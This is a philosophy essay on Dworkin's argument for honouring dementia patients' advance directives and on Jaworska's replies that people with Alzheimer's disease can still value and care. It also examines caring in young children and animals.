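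This is a good answer to Dresser, but it protects fewer directives than it may seem. Many people surely refuse treatment in their directives because they expect dementia to be miserable. If we read these directives as Bae reads Margo's, we should treat these people if they turn out to be happy, which is what Dresser wants.

A defender of Dworkin can also deny that only the patient's present interests matter. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* describes the self as a life that extends over years of memory and anticipation, so that looking only at how Margo feels today leaves out most of who she is. Similarly, we carry out people's wills even though they are no longer alive to care. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a living patient can object to having her earlier wishes carried out.

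Dresser's doubt about whole-life plans weakens the argument from welfare more than the argument from autonomy. Someone who has lived one day at a time can still sign a directive, and Dworkin thinks the right to do so doesn't depend on having used one's autonomy well. But if she never cared about the shape of her life, it is hard to see how a contented old age with dementia could spoil it. Plans also change. Carter recalls being certain at eighteen, as the singer in a band, that a life without a chance at a musical career would be incomplete, and later dropping the idea after noticing how bad the music was. Dworkin could fairly reply that Carter reconsidered a conviction and rejected it, whereas Margo has only forgotten hers.

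### Does Dworkin undervalue life with dementia?

Byers accepts that people may shape their lives and that they often have to give up some happiness now for something better later. She gives the example of studying a dull subject over the holidays instead of relaxing with friends. But she objects that Dworkin treats the happiness of a person with dementia as worth very little, and as adding almost nothing to that person's life as a whole.

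She also questions his assumption that dementia damages the life that came before it. If the village doctor develops dementia at seventy-five and spends six years pottering happily in a care-home garden, the patients she cured are still cured. It isn't obvious why those years should be a bad ending to her life when they could be a pleasant last chapter that has little to do with the rest. Dworkin would say it depends on what the doctor herself thought. But unlike the student who gives up his holiday and can expect to be glad of it later, Margo will get nothing from the sacrifice her directive requires.

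Byers discusses a related objection to the argument from welfare, made by the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins. Hawkins holds that nothing is good for a person unless it improves her experience or she values it at the time. Dying of pneumonia wouldn't improve Margo's experience, and she wouldn't value it, since she is happy and no longer identifies with her directive. If Hawkins is right, following the directive can't be in Margo's best interests, although respect for her autonomy might still require it.

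Dworkin could reply that Margo herself, not he, placed a low value on her present life, and that he only takes her at her word. This reply works for the argument from autonomy, since we let competent people make choices we think are mistaken. It works less well for the argument from welfare, because there Dworkin claims that she really is better off dying, so he needs to show that her earlier judgment was right.

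### The two premises

Dworkin's argument from welfare needs the premise that *people with dementia form no new critical interests*. If painting had become as important to Margo as her neighbours' health was to the doctor, she would think her life worse without it even if she were just as cheerful. She would then have a new critical interest as well as her earlier ones. Somebody would have to weigh them against each other, and her old convictions alone would not be enough to justify letting her die on grounds of welfare.

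If she can also still act on convictions of her own, at least with help, her wish for treatment would cancel the directive, just as the competent Witness's plea cancels his. So the argument from autonomy needs the premise that people with serious dementia lack the capacity for autonomy. Some critics attack it by rejecting the integrity view. *Advance decisions in dementia*, for instance, claims that these patients keep some right to make their own choices because choosing gives them a sense of liberty.

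Dworkin bases both premises on the idea that a person needs a grasp of her life as a whole. Margo has almost certainly lost that grasp, so the dispute is mainly about whether she needs it. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts most of Dworkin's other ideas but denies both premises.

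## Jaworska's first reply: people with Alzheimer's disease can still value

Dworkin thought that Margo could have convictions about what makes her life good only if she grasped it as a whole. Jaworska thinks he asked for too much. A woman who can't say what year it is, or give a connected account of her past, may still believe that it is good to help people. On Jaworska's view, that belief is enough to give her a critical interest. Her argument in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* runs roughly like this:

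1. People have critical interests because they value things, so anyone who still values something has a critical interest in it now.
2. Someone who values a thing, and doesn't merely desire it, thinks she would be making a mistake if she stopped wanting it. Her sense of her own worth usually depends on it as well.
3. Neither of these attitudes requires a grasp of one's life as a whole.
4. Some people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease have these attitudes, and the way the disease damages the brain makes this unsurprising.
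5. These people therefore still have critical interests, and what they want now is not just a matter of enjoyment.
6. The capacity to value is the core of the capacity for autonomy, and other people can supply much of what a patient needs in order to act on her values.
7. These people therefore keep enough of the capacity for autonomy for their present values to guide their care.

Jaworska uses the claim that these patients still have critical interests against Dworkin's argument from welfare, and the claim that they keep some capacity for autonomy against his argument that Margo's directive still binds her carers. Someone could accept one claim and reject the other. Neither requires the patient to have become a different person. Waissbluth attributes to Jaworska the view that a new person arises with Alzheimer's disease, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Jaworska treats that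 idea as a separate challenge to Dworkin.

### How valuing differs from wanting

Suppose a man looks forward to a detective series every Thursday and also visits his sister, who is ill. He only wants to watch the series, so if we told him that he would lose interest in it within a year, he would shrug, because he could watch something else. But he values his sister's health, so if we told him that in a year he would no longer care whether she was well, he would be alarmed and think that something would have to go wrong with him first.

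Jaworska's test is stricter than Frankfurt's. Frankfurt's willing addict wants to go on craving the drug, but he might also admit that losing the craving would not be a mistake. In that case he doesn't value the drug in Jaworska's sense, however much he enjoys it.

People's reactions to their own failures show the link between valuing and self-worth. The man is annoyed when he misses an episode but ashamed when he forgets his sister's operation. Such reactions are a useful but imperfect sign of valuing. Someone may think less of himself for losing his hair without believing that hair is worth caring about, and a woman may value the survival of whales without thinking any better or worse of herself for it.

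Dworkin was right that some judgments, such as the village doctor's about retiring early, need a view of one's whole life. But the doctor doesn't need such a view to believe that a sick neighbour ought to have help. The man who is alarmed at the thought of not caring about his sister is comparing how he is now with how he might be. He could do this even if he had forgotten their childhood and had no idea where his life was heading. To be ashamed, he only needs to know that he let her down and to mind being someone who does that.

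Jennifer Hawkins agrees with Jaworska on this point. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* she imagines a patient, Rupina, who has lost the sense of her life as a whole but still cares deeply about certain things, and not only for the experiences they give her. She also points out that Dworkin said he would discuss only the last stage of Alzheimer's disease, although his examples seem to be of people in the middle stage. He could therefore answer Jaworska by limiting his conclusions to severe dementia, but then they would no longer apply to anyone much like Margo.

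A better answer for Dworkin is that he defined critical interests by a person's convictions about what makes *her life* good. A woman can believe that it is good to help people without having any view about her life, and she would then value helping people without having a critical interest in it. Jaworska uses a broader definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes critical interests as interests in having what one values or cares about become a reality, and gives the example of a sailor who wants his beautiful wooden boat preserved. The sailor is thinking about the boat, and it would be odd to tell him that he had only an experiential interest in it until he had worked out what it contributed to his life. If the narrower definition were correct, Dworkin's two kinds of interest would leave out much of what healthy adults care about, so Jaworska's definition seems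 better.

### Two patients

Several of Jaworska's examples come from people who worked closely with patients. One is about a patient studied by Steven Sabat, an American psychologist known for his long conversations with people who have Alzheimer's disease. Hirsch (2023) bases a case on this patient in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents* and calls her Martha, so some details of the case may be Hirsch's own.

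Martha is seventy-five and has had Alzheimer's disease for five years. She can't name the day, month or year, and has trouble finding her way around her day centre. She regularly takes part in research on the disease. When people ask her about it, she says that she could have refused, but "if I can help myself and others, I will". She seems particularly satisfied after a session, and reacts aggressively when not allowed to take part.

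Martha's remark is the best evidence because she gives a reason. She says that she had a choice and that helping was worth choosing, not that the sessions are fun. This suggests that she would think it a mistake not to want to help. Her satisfaction afterwards also fits the idea that helping makes her think better of herself.

A sceptic could say that Martha is repeating the kind of thing a polite woman of her generation has said all her life. She may also just enjoy the researchers' attention and be angry when it stops. Her remark alone can't rule this out. It would help to know whether she would be as keen if she were told a session was only for practice and would help nobody, or whether she would choose a dull but useful task over a pleasant one that wasn't useful.

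The other patient is Mrs Rogoff, whose case Packard retells from Jaworska's article. She had been an excellent cook and was very proud of it. She developed dementia in her early eighties, but her reputation as a cook still mattered to her a great deal, and she got upset whenever her housekeeper, Fran, took over the cooking. Fran responded by giving her small jobs in the kitchen.

This case mainly shows the link with self-worth. If Mrs Rogoff had only liked being in the kitchen, Fran's cooking would not have threatened her. She seems to have been upset because she thought of herself as the cook and someone else was cooking. Packard thinks missing a favourite television programme would be a much smaller loss.

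A sceptic could point out that changes to a routine often distress people with dementia, and that some get very upset when somebody moves a chair. The strength of Mrs Rogoff's reaction is therefore weak evidence that she still valued cooking. The evidence would be stronger if she had also been hurt when a guest praised Fran's soup, or ashamed of a dish she had burnt, because a disturbed routine would not explain either. We also don't know whether she thought good cooking was worth caring about or only liked being admired for it.

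Neither case is conclusive, but the sceptic needs a different explanation for each, and has to set aside what Martha says about her own reasons. Jaworska also doesn't need every patient to be like these two. Dworkin made a general claim about people with serious dementia, and a few clear counterexamples would refute it. Those counterexamples would not show whether Margo values painting or only likes the colours.

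### What the disease damages first

Jaworska begins her article with a remark by the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria that a man "does not consist of memory alone", but also has feeling, will and moral being. She appeals to neuroscience to support the same idea. Alzheimer's disease doesn't damage the whole brain at once, and the abilities it usually damages first are not the ones valuing most obviously depends on.

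Jaworska's argument starts with the hippocampus, according to a summary by Vegetarian for Life, a British charity for older vegetarians and vegans. People need this structure deep inside the brain to form lasting memories of events. Alzheimer's disease typically damages it and the tissue next to it early, so a patient may forget this morning's conversation but still talk, recognize her family and remember a good deal about her youth. As the damage spreads through the outer layer of the brain, she has more and more trouble with words, finding her way and tasks that have several steps. The areas that control movement and basic sensation usually keep working longest.

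This explains why someone might lose her sense of her life as a whole fairly early, and why she may be unable to plan. To follow her own life story, a person has to keep adding to it, and Martha can't add what happened last week. But a person doesn't need to remember last week to believe that helping others is good, any more than she needs to remember learning French to speak it.

A woman with a badly damaged hippocampus would ask the same question six times in an hour whether or not she had values. The evidence from neuroscience therefore undermines the common inference that, because she repeats herself, nothing can matter to her for more than a few minutes.

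The evidence about the brain doesn't show that Martha can still value things. No single part of the brain is responsible for valuing, so nobody can check on a scan that the ability is intact. Valuing presumably involves emotion as well as judgment, and the amygdala, which helps give events their emotional weight, also tends to shrink fairly early in the disease. The order of damage varies between patients too. It is roughly reversed in the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, and whose first sign is often that a patient no longer minds breaking social rules. The brain evidence makes it more plausible that Martha means what she says, but we still have to rely on what she says and does.

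### Valuing as the core of autonomy

Dworkin thought that a person has the capacity for autonomy if she can act on preferences, convictions or a character that are really hers. Jaworska argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this fails to distinguish the ability to have convictions from the ability to act on them. She thinks the first matters most, because any decision a person could call her own starts from her convictions. If she has convictions but can't work out how to act on them, somebody else can help her.

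Healthy people get this kind of help all the time. A surgeon whose secretary keeps her diary and books her trains is no less in charge of her life than one who does these things herself. Martha needs far more help, because she can't remember when the next session is, get herself there or judge whether she is well enough to go. But her carers can do these things for her, and her wish to help with the research gives them their reason to take her there rather than anywhere else.

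Hirsch lists four abilities that many theories of autonomy require: understanding the situation, controlling one's actions, actively exercising one's autonomy, and acting for reasons or values of one's own. Martha would fail most tests based on this list. Yet Hirsch thinks Martha's lasting concern for the research reflects the requirement that autonomous people act on what is important to them. Hirsch concludes that carers owe patients like Martha help in exercising the autonomy they have left, even though these patients don't usually have the same right as other adults to accept or refuse treatment.

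In a sentence that Waissbluth quotes, Jaworska says that the capacity to value makes possible only "the most minimal and basic level of autonomy", and that people need other capacities to develop it further. She doesn't claim that Martha is as autonomous as her doctors, but she does claim that this minimal level is enough to give a patient's present values authority over her care. In general terms, *Remaining True to Ourselves* describes this as the view that being able to value, care or find meaning in things gives a person's present perspective a certain standing.

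Other philosophers require even less than Jaworska does. Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher who also replied to Dworkin, thinks that an important part of autonomy is being able to control one's experiences by making choices. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a patient who can still choose between the garden and the television has some autonomy that deserves protection, whether or not she values either. This view would cover many more people than Jaworska's. Dworkin can also resist it more easily, because he can accept that such choices deserve some protection and still deny that they can override a considered decision about whether to go on living.

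Dworkin's best reply to Jaworska is that autonomy is the capacity to give one's life a structure, and that if a carer does all the structuring, the life is no longer the patient's own work. This reply has some force when the patient's values conflict. Suppose a man with moderate dementia values both honesty and his wife's peace of mind, and doesn't notice that the truth about his illness would upset her. His son has to decide which value should take priority. He can consult his father's past and watch how he reacts, but he will still have to do some of the ranking himself. Jaworska's comparison with ordinary help works best for patients whose few remaining values rarely conflict. There may be many such patients, since people with fewer values have fewer conflicts between them.

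### Are these only remnants of old values?

Mrs Rogoff was proud of her cooking long before she became ill, and Martha very probably already thought at forty that it was good to help people. Neither seems to have come to value anything new. Hawkins reads Jaworska as claiming only that patients can retain the capacity to value, even if they no longer form new values, whereas Vegetarian for Life reports her as saying that they can develop new interests. The more modest claim is safer, because somebody who doesn't remember meeting a new neighbour yesterday will find it hard, though perhaps not impossible, to befriend him.

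A value formed long ago is still a value. Most sixty-year-olds formed their deepest attachments decades ago, and nobody calls their love for their children a mere remnant. The question is whether Mrs Rogoff still holds the value or only acts from habit, like the woman who folds napkins from long practice. Mrs Rogoff minded being replaced, which a habit of cooking would not explain.

A harder version of the objection starts from a point Jaworska accepts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that what remains is usually a reduced version of what the person valued before. She imagines a woman who once valued independence above all and was adamantly against having her life prolonged if she developed Alzheimer's disease. In the moderate stage, the woman has lost her commitment to independence but still values her ties to her family, so she has a strong interest in living. Dworkin could reply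 that she already valued her family when she decided against living with dementia, and that she weighed both values and put independence first. She has learned nothing new about her family since then, and has only stopped valuing the independence she once ranked above it.

Jaworska could reply that healthy people also lose values without reasoning their way to the change. A lawyer who wanted at thirty to become a judge may find at fifty that he no longer cares about it, and be unable to say why. We don't hold him to his earlier ranking of his values. The cases are not quite alike, however, because the lawyer could reconsider and take up his old ambition again if somebody reminded him of it, and the woman with dementia may be unable to do this.

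The woman's love for her family may give her a critical interest in living, but her earlier wish not to live with dementia was also based on a critical interest. Hawkins observes that Jaworska has replaced a conflict between a critical interest and an experiential one with a conflict between two critical interests, and that somebody could still argue that the earlier one should take priority. Jaworska's reply to Dworkin's argument from welfare doesn't rule this out, so she also needs her reply to his argument from autonomy. If the woman still has authority over her own life, her carers can set her earlier values aside when they conflict with her present ones, as they would for anybody who had changed her mind.

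Jaworska does allow a patient's earlier wishes to settle what happens to the patient once the patient can no longer value anything. As Hawkins says, Jaworska and Dworkin agree that earlier wishes can become decisive, but disagree about when in the course of the disease this happens.

### Do carers see values that are not there?

We know about Mrs Rogoff only because somebody interpreted her distress as wounded pride. People who are fond of a patient may be especially ready to see her former self in whatever she does now. A daughter who hears her mother hum a hymn may want to believe that her mother still has her faith, but her mother may only remember the tune. Sabat's kind of research has a similar weakness. Long conversations with a few people can reveal things that a memory test would miss, but the researcher has to interpret broken sentences and comes to like the people he studies.

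This is a fair warning about any single case, but it doesn't justify assuming that the values are absent, because carers can also make the opposite mistake. Staff who have read "dementia" on a chart may put Martha's anger down to the disease and never ask what she is angry about. We also infer healthy adults' values from their behaviour, and we check our guesses by seeing whether they predict what the person does. Fran could do the same. If Mrs Rogoff's pride was at stake, a job that visibly contributed to the dinner should have calmed her more than folding tea towels did.

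Jaworska could not say how many patients are like Martha. According to Hirsch, she acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically documented caring in people with Alzheimer's disease, although psychologists had done so for children. Her examples show that caring is possible with the disease, but systematic studies of patients are needed to show how common it is.

### The judgment that a small child may not make

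Jaworska's definition of valuing fits Martha better than it fits a three-year-old. A girl that age may want her baby brother to get well, cry when he is ill and ask about him at breakfast. But to meet the definition, she would also have to think that she would be making a mistake if she stopped wanting him to get well. She would have to imagine no longer wanting it and disapprove, and she may well be unable to think about her own desires in this way.

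Nothing the girl does at breakfast suggests that she judges, even implicitly, that she would be wrong to stop caring about her brother. If her father said that it didn't matter whether the baby got better, she would probably be indignant and tell him that it did. But this shows that she thinks her brother's health matters, which is a thought about him and not about her own caring. The link with self-worth doesn't help much either. She may be proud when she fetches the blanket, but she could be just as worried about him if it had never occurred to her that being worried made her a good sister.

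So Jaworska's account of valuing, which she used to defend people who can no longer reflect on their lives, still requires a little reflection. This barely weakens her case against Dworkin, since Martha had decades of practice at making such judgments and may still make them without effort. But if the girl's concern for her brother is her own, that can't be because she values his health in this demanding sense. Packard avoids the problem by treating Jaworska's "valuing" and her later term "caring" as synonyms, citing the philosopher Jeffrey Seidman's claim that "valuing just is caring". But the football supporter cares about his club without thinking it worth caring about, which is a reason to distinguish the two. In her 2007 article, Jaworska makes caring the basic notion and no longer requires reflection.

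## Jaworska's second reply: caring needs no reflection

Jaworska's first reply to Dworkin left out the three-year-old girl, because it required people to think, at least implicitly, that they would be wrong to stop caring. Eight years later, in *Caring and Internality*, Jaworska dropped this requirement. She argued that people can care about something without reflecting on their desires or judging anything to be worth caring about, and that their caring is still their own. If this is right, the girl's concern for her baby brother is as much her own as an adult's would be, and so is the devotion of a man with dementia who could no longer say whether his wife was worth waiting for.

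The article is mainly a reply to Frankfurt. Jaworska agrees with him that philosophers have overemphasized our ability to reason about what to do, and that caring is central to how human beings run their lives. But she thinks he still made caring too intellectual by tying it to an attitude towards one's own desires.

### What caring consists of

Jaworska defines caring as a "structured compound of various less complex emotions, emotional predispositions, and also desires", which unfolds reliably over time in response to what happens to the thing cared about. The typical components she lists, quoted in Wonderly's *On Being Attached* (2016), include joy when the thing flourishes, frustration at its misfortunes, anger at people who heedlessly cause them, pride in its successes, disappointment at its failures, and desires to help bring about the successes and prevent the failures.

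None of these amounts to caring by itself. We may wince when a stranger slips on the ice and forget him a minute later. We would care about him if we also wondered later whether he had broken anything, and were glad to hear that he hadn't.

Jaworska draws on Bennett Helm, an American philosopher of emotion, to explain what makes all these emotions parts of one attitude. Helm thinks each emotion commits a person to other emotions. If the girl is frightened for her brother when he goes into hospital, it makes sense for her to be relieved when he comes home well and sad if he doesn't. If she felt nothing either way, we would begin to doubt that she had been frightened *for him*. The emotions can be directed at different things. She may be afraid of the needle, angry with the boy who pushed the pram over and grateful to the nurse, but her brother is what Helm calls the *focus* of all three.

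Everything on Jaworska's list is about how the brother fares, so none of it requires the girl to have a view about her own fear or relief.

### A baby brother and a toy truck

Suppose the girl cares about her brother and also has a toy truck that she merely wants to play with. Her reactions might differ as follows.

| What happens | Her brother | The truck |
|---|---|---|
| He gets hurt, or it gets damaged | Distress, anger at whoever knocked him over, a wish to comfort him | Annoyance if it no longer rolls, indifference to a scratch |
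| Somebody helps him, or mends it | Relief and gratitude, even if she gains nothing herself | Pleasure at being able to play again |
| He is away, or it is missing | She misses him, wonders if he is all right and saves him a biscuit | She wants it when she thinks of it, and another truck will do |
| He comes back, or it turns up | Joy, then fresh worry if he looks pale | Pleasure until she has had enough of it |

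No single reaction settles whether a child cares about someone. Small children often scream louder over a broken toy than over a brother's grazed knee, and a girl who loves her brother may still be furious that he gets all the attention. Her caring shows in the pattern of her reactions, which is easiest to see when something is good for him but not enjoyable for her. Suppose he is having a lovely time at their grandmother's without her. If she cares about him, she may be cross at being left out but will probably also be pleased to hear that he laughed at the ducks, which would not console her if she only wanted someone to play with.

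Wonderly describes a third possibility in the case of Blake, a two-year-old with a red blanket. Blake looks for the blanket as soon as he wakes. He is inconsolable if he is hurt and it isn't there, and he rejects a nearly identical one. He clearly wants the blanket in a different way than the girl wants the truck, since no other blanket will do. But he doesn't mind how filthy or tattered it gets, as long as it comforts him.

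Wonderly calls this *security-based attachment*. On her definition, an attached person has a lasting desire to engage with one particular thing that nothing else can replace, feels less secure when separated from it, and tends to feel more secure when they are together again. To feel secure, in her sense, is to be confident that one is all right and can cope. Attachment of this kind is largely about oneself. A wife who cares about her husband for his sake may also be attached to him for her own. Someone can also care without being attached, as in Wonderly's example of a man who wishes his faraway sister well but doesn't need her around to feel secure.

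Wonderly's distinction between attachment and caring makes it harder to tell who cares. A child who clings to her mother, or the man with dementia who waits at the window for his wife, might be attached without caring. But if his wife arrives coughing and he fusses with her scarf, or tells her to go home and rest although he wants her to stay, he is responding to how *she* is. The distinction usefully refines Jaworska's account, because the sign that parents and nurses notice most easily, crying at a separation, fits attachment at least as well as caring.

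### The argument that young children care

Jaworska argues that caring does not depend on reflection, because many young children and people with Alzheimer's disease care about people and things without reflecting to any significant degree.

She also points out, according to Packard, that people can discover what they care about. Suppose a man thinks he no longer has feelings for the village he left at eighteen. He reads that the council may close its school. He is furious, writes letters for a month, and is surprised by how relieved he is when the school stays open. He has found out that he cares about the village. If caring about it had required him to endorse his caring, it seems he should have known already that he cared.

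This second argument is weaker. Frankfurt allowed that people can take a stand on their own feelings without being fully aware of it, so the man might have discovered that he endorsed his feelings when he discovered that he cared. The argument from children doesn't have this problem, because we have no reason to think a two-year-old has taken a hidden stand on her feelings.

Frankfurt could answer that a two-year-old has only a forerunner of caring, but he would then need to say what is missing. The girl has the fear, the relief, the anger and the wish to help. She may lack only the desire to go on wanting her brother to be well. Now imagine a woman who wants her brother to be well and wants to keep wanting it, but who feels nothing when he is in danger or when he recovers. Most of us would say that she wishes she cared about him. A desire about a desire is therefore not enough for caring,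 and the girl's emotions seem to matter more. This doesn't prove that the further desire is unnecessary, but those who think caring requires it need to explain why.

Someone could still reserve the word "caring" for what adults do. That would only be a dispute about a word unless the adult form differed in some important way. Frankfurt thinks it does, because he holds that only reflective creatures can make a desire their own. To answer him, Jaworska has to show that the girl's concern is her own, whatever we call it.

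### How caring ties a life together

Jaworska adapts a test from Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on planning. Bratman starts from the fact that an agent lasts through time. A woman books a holiday in March and boards the plane in July. In between, she remembers the booking, turns down an invitation for the same week, and packs because of what she decided in March. Philosophers call such connections between a person's earlier and later states of mind *Lockean ties*, after John Locke, who explained personal identity partly through memory. Bratman proposes that some attitudes have the function of creating and maintaining these ties. Because these attitudes help make the woman one agent over those months, he counts an action they guide as guided by her.

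Bratman thinks an attitude is our own if its function is to hold our mental life together. He finds this function mainly in plans and policies, especially policies about which desires to treat as reasons. For example, a man might have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge. Few three-year-olds have such policies. Jaworska accepts Bratman's general idea but argues that caring also has this function.

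The girl's caring about her brother connects her states of mind over several days. On Monday he has a fever and she is frightened. At breakfast on Tuesday she asks whether he is better. On Wednesday he sits up, and she is relieved, which makes sense only because she was worried before. She also decides to keep a drawing to show him when he can come downstairs. These states are connected because caring about him partly *consists* in being disposed to have later reactions that follow on from earlier ones. Her hunger on Tuesday, by contrast, is not a response to her hunger on Monday.

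Jaworska says that caring "imbues the object with importance". This importance can support steady intentions and plans, help a person follow them, and so "weave the web of unified agency", in a phrase Wonderly quotes. The girl's plan for the drawing is small, but she still has it after lunch and a nap.

This account avoids the regress that Watson raised against Frankfurt, because Jaworska doesn't require a further attitude that approves of the girl's concern. The concern helps make the girl a single agent from Monday to Wednesday, and so it is part of her. According to Packard, Jaworska holds that all caring is internal and that nobody can be "a passive bystander" to it. The mourner with the urge to laugh can stand back and watch the urge arise, but the girl can't watch her love for her brother that way, because she is the one who is worried.

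A craving seems to pass the test too, because it can organize a smoker's week. He buys cigarettes on Saturday because the shop is closed on Sunday, and he looks forward all morning to his break at eleven. Jaworska therefore has to distinguish what an attitude must do to be that attitude from what it merely leads to. A man could crave cigarettes without making plans about them, but someone whose feelings about his sister on Monday had no bearing on his feelings about her on Tuesday would not care about her. I think this distinction holds, but her reply depends heavily on it.

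Dementia raises a harder problem than childhood. Suppose a woman with moderate dementia hears that her sister has had a fall. She is frightened, but an hour later she has forgotten. When her son tells her that her sister is fine, she is pleased but can't be relieved, because she doesn't remember being afraid. Some of the ties that caring usually creates are missing. If an attitude were our own only to the extent that it unified our lives, her love for her sister would have become less her own just because her memory had got worse.

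That would be hard to accept, and Jaworska's account doesn't require it. She includes emotional *predispositions* in caring, and the woman's predisposition has outlasted her memory of the news. She reacts with alarm whenever somebody tells her that her sister is hurt, as she has for sixty years. The sensible reading of the test is that caring passes because of the kind of attitude it is, even when a poor memory stops it from having its full effect. A defender of Frankfurt might ask for the same allowance, so that a wish counts as endorsed if the person *would* endorse it on a good day. But the woman's concern for her sister is active every time she hears her sister's name, not only on good days.

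### Moral standing and minimal autonomy

In a second article of 2007, Jaworska connected caring with *full moral standing*, the especially strong kind of moral claim that we associate with persons. An animal has some moral standing if, for example, it is wrong in itself to make it suffer. Jaworska proposed that the emotional capacity to care is enough for full moral standing. She appealed to our intuitions about cases in which the interests of one phase of a person's life conflict with those of another. For example, we may think it is fine for parents to put a newborn through an unpleasant treatment purely for the sake of the adult she will become. If the same treatment meant that a four-year-old could never again see the grandfather she loves, we would probably think that her present loss matters apart from its effect on her future. Packard draws a practical conclusion from Jaworska's work,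 using the example of Amanda, a two-year-old who wants to stay in the park to share her toys. If she only finds sharing fun, her parents can take her home without much thought, but if she wants to share because she cares about her friends, they need a better reason.

Jaworska (2008), in *Caring, Minimal Autonomy, and the Limits of Liberalism*, applied the idea to adults who *can* reflect. She begins with a case reported by the surgeon Atul Gawande. Lazaroff, a city administrator in his early sixties, had untreatable cancer that was paralysing his lower body, and he had a few months to live at most. An operation on his spine offered a slim hope of getting some strength back, but he had a poor chance of surviving it and going home. He chose the operation. Gawande thought he had chosen badly, and the choice contradicted values that Lazaroff had professed. Jaworska warns against inferring from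 this that he was not really exercising his autonomy and that his doctors could have stepped in. A choice that goes against a person's values may come from something he cares about, and it may then deserve the highest level of protection against interference. Lazaroff was still talking about the day he would go back to work, and he may have cared about that life more than he valued a peaceful death. In her first reply to Dworkin, Jaworska had made valuing the core of autonomy, but she now thinks that caring can be enough for a minimal form of it. This doesn't give the three-year-old a right to refuse surgery, since the child couldn't understand what she was refusing.

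### Shoemaker, Helm and Sripada

Other philosophers have tried to explain which attitudes are a person's own in terms of what she cares about, but they disagree about how much it takes to care about something.

David Shoemaker published an account in 2003 that resembles Jaworska's. He thinks people who care about something are emotionally vulnerable to its fortunes, feeling better when it does well and worse when it does badly, and want to protect it or help it develop. This account does not exclude three-year-olds. Shoemaker distinguishes caring from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires some grasp of the demands other people make on us. Packard's Amanda cares about her friends, but Packard doubts that she meets this condition.

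Helm's account counts more as caring than Jaworska needs. He thinks dogs can care, and young children easily qualify. He also thinks we can care about something only under a certain description. According to Wonderly, his example is someone who cares about a jug only as a thing for pouring water and doesn't mind a chip in the handle. Blake might then care about his blanket as a comforter, and even the girl might care about her truck as a plaything. But Helm thinks valuing takes more than caring, because it involves emotions such as pride and shame, which concern what sort of person one is. On his view, a small child can care about many things before she values any of them.

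Chandra Sripada, in *Self-Expression* (2016), says that people are morally responsible for actions that express their cares. He thinks caring about something affects a person's motives, her feelings, how she evaluates things and whether she is committed to going on caring. The three-year-old shows the first two effects clearly and the others faintly at best. She therefore counts as caring if Sripada's list describes how caring usually shows itself in adults, but not if every item is required. In that case, his view is closer to Frankfurt's than it first appears.

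### Caring about something and wishing you didn't

A woman's brother has stolen from her for years. She has decided to have nothing more to do with him, but she still jumps whenever the phone rings late, and she slept badly the whole week he was in hospital. She sincerely wishes she didn't care. Frankfurt would say her concern is external to her if she has firmly rejected it. Jaworska thinks a person's caring is always her own, so she has to say the woman's concern is too.

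Jaworska's answer fits how the woman herself would probably describe her situation. She would say "I wish I didn't care about him", not that some strange force makes her lie awake. Both the caring and the wish to stop are her own. Other unwelcome fixations are easy to mistake for caring. Wonderly describes Olivia, who is obsessed with a co-worker and secretly ruins his application to a distant college so that he will stay near her. Even if Olivia hated her obsession, she would not be caring against her will, because she doesn't care how he fares.

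Jaworska's view is harder to accept when what the person cares about is bad. Suppose a father grew up with a strict code of family honour that he now thinks is cruel. When his daughter marries a man her relatives disapprove of, he still feels deeply ashamed and is angry with the cousins who gossip. His feelings about the family's honour have all the structure Jaworska describes, so she must count his concern for it as his own, although he badly wants to be rid of it.

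I think this is the right result. The father has to struggle with *himself*, and a friend who told him that the shame had nothing to do with him would be flattering him. But his friends should still help him do what he thinks he should, which is to congratulate his daughter. So an adult's endorsement can help settle which of her own concerns other people should support, even if it isn't what makes those concerns hers. The three-year-old has made no judgment against her love for her brother, so nobody can appeal to one to set that love aside.

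### Animals that seem to care

*Five Theses About Caring* argues that animals can care and that to care is to value. If this is right, Jaworska's account may include far more creatures than she wanted, such as a dog that whines outside the room where its owner lies ill, leaves its food uneaten, and leaps about when she comes out.

Wonderly's distinction helps here because much of what dogs do fits attachment. The dog might be content if its owner were just as ill but within reach. It is harder to say this about a chimpanzee that nurses an injured infant for weeks and then seems to grieve when the infant dies.

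Jaworska would do better to accept that some animals care than to deny that chimpanzees have the emotions she has in mind. She could defend the denial by adding requirements for having those emotions, but each one risks excluding two-year-olds as well. Accepting that some animals care doesn't weaken her answer about the girl, because the girl's concern for her brother is no less her own if a chimpanzee's concern for its infant belongs to the chimpanzee in much the same way.

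The objection is a bigger problem for Jaworska's claim about moral standing. If the capacity to care is sufficient for full moral standing, any animal that can care has it, and it is very hard to justify using such animals in harmful research. Some people will welcome that conclusion, but others will think caring explains less than Jaworska hoped. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry she wrote with Julie Tannenbaum, concedes that no existing account fully succeeds in giving full standing to infants and people with cognitive impairments without also giving it to most animals.

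Jaworska also wanted to account for the part caring plays in characteristically human agency. An adult's love for her brother can lead her to plan his birthday and make it a rule never to mention his divorce, which no chimpanzee could do. But the three-year-old couldn't do most of this either. Human and animal caring therefore seem to differ in degree, with small children somewhere in the middle.

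### Does the child have to see her brother as important?

Jeffrey Seidman, an American philosopher, adopted much of Jaworska's account in 2008 but added the condition that someone who cares about a thing is disposed to see it as a source of reasons for acting and feeling. Wonderly takes Jaworska to require that a carer have "the concept of importance". She suspects that Blake, at two, may not be sophisticated enough to meet either condition, which is partly why she doubts that he cares about his blanket.

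If these conditions demand much thought, Jaworska has excluded the children she set out to include. But an account could require the girl to think that her brother matters without requiring reflection, because that thought is about him and not about her own caring.

Her actions suggest that she has this thought. She drops her truck when he screams. When her mother asks why she is taking the blanket upstairs, she says that he is cold, and so treats a fact about him as a reason to act. A child doesn't need the word "important" to have this thought, any more than she needs the word "dangerous" to keep away from a hot stove.

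Seidman's condition is therefore compatible with Jaworska's main claim, although it may raise the age at which children start to care. A three-year-old who explains about the blanket clearly meets the condition, but a fourteen-month-old who pats a crying playmate may not.

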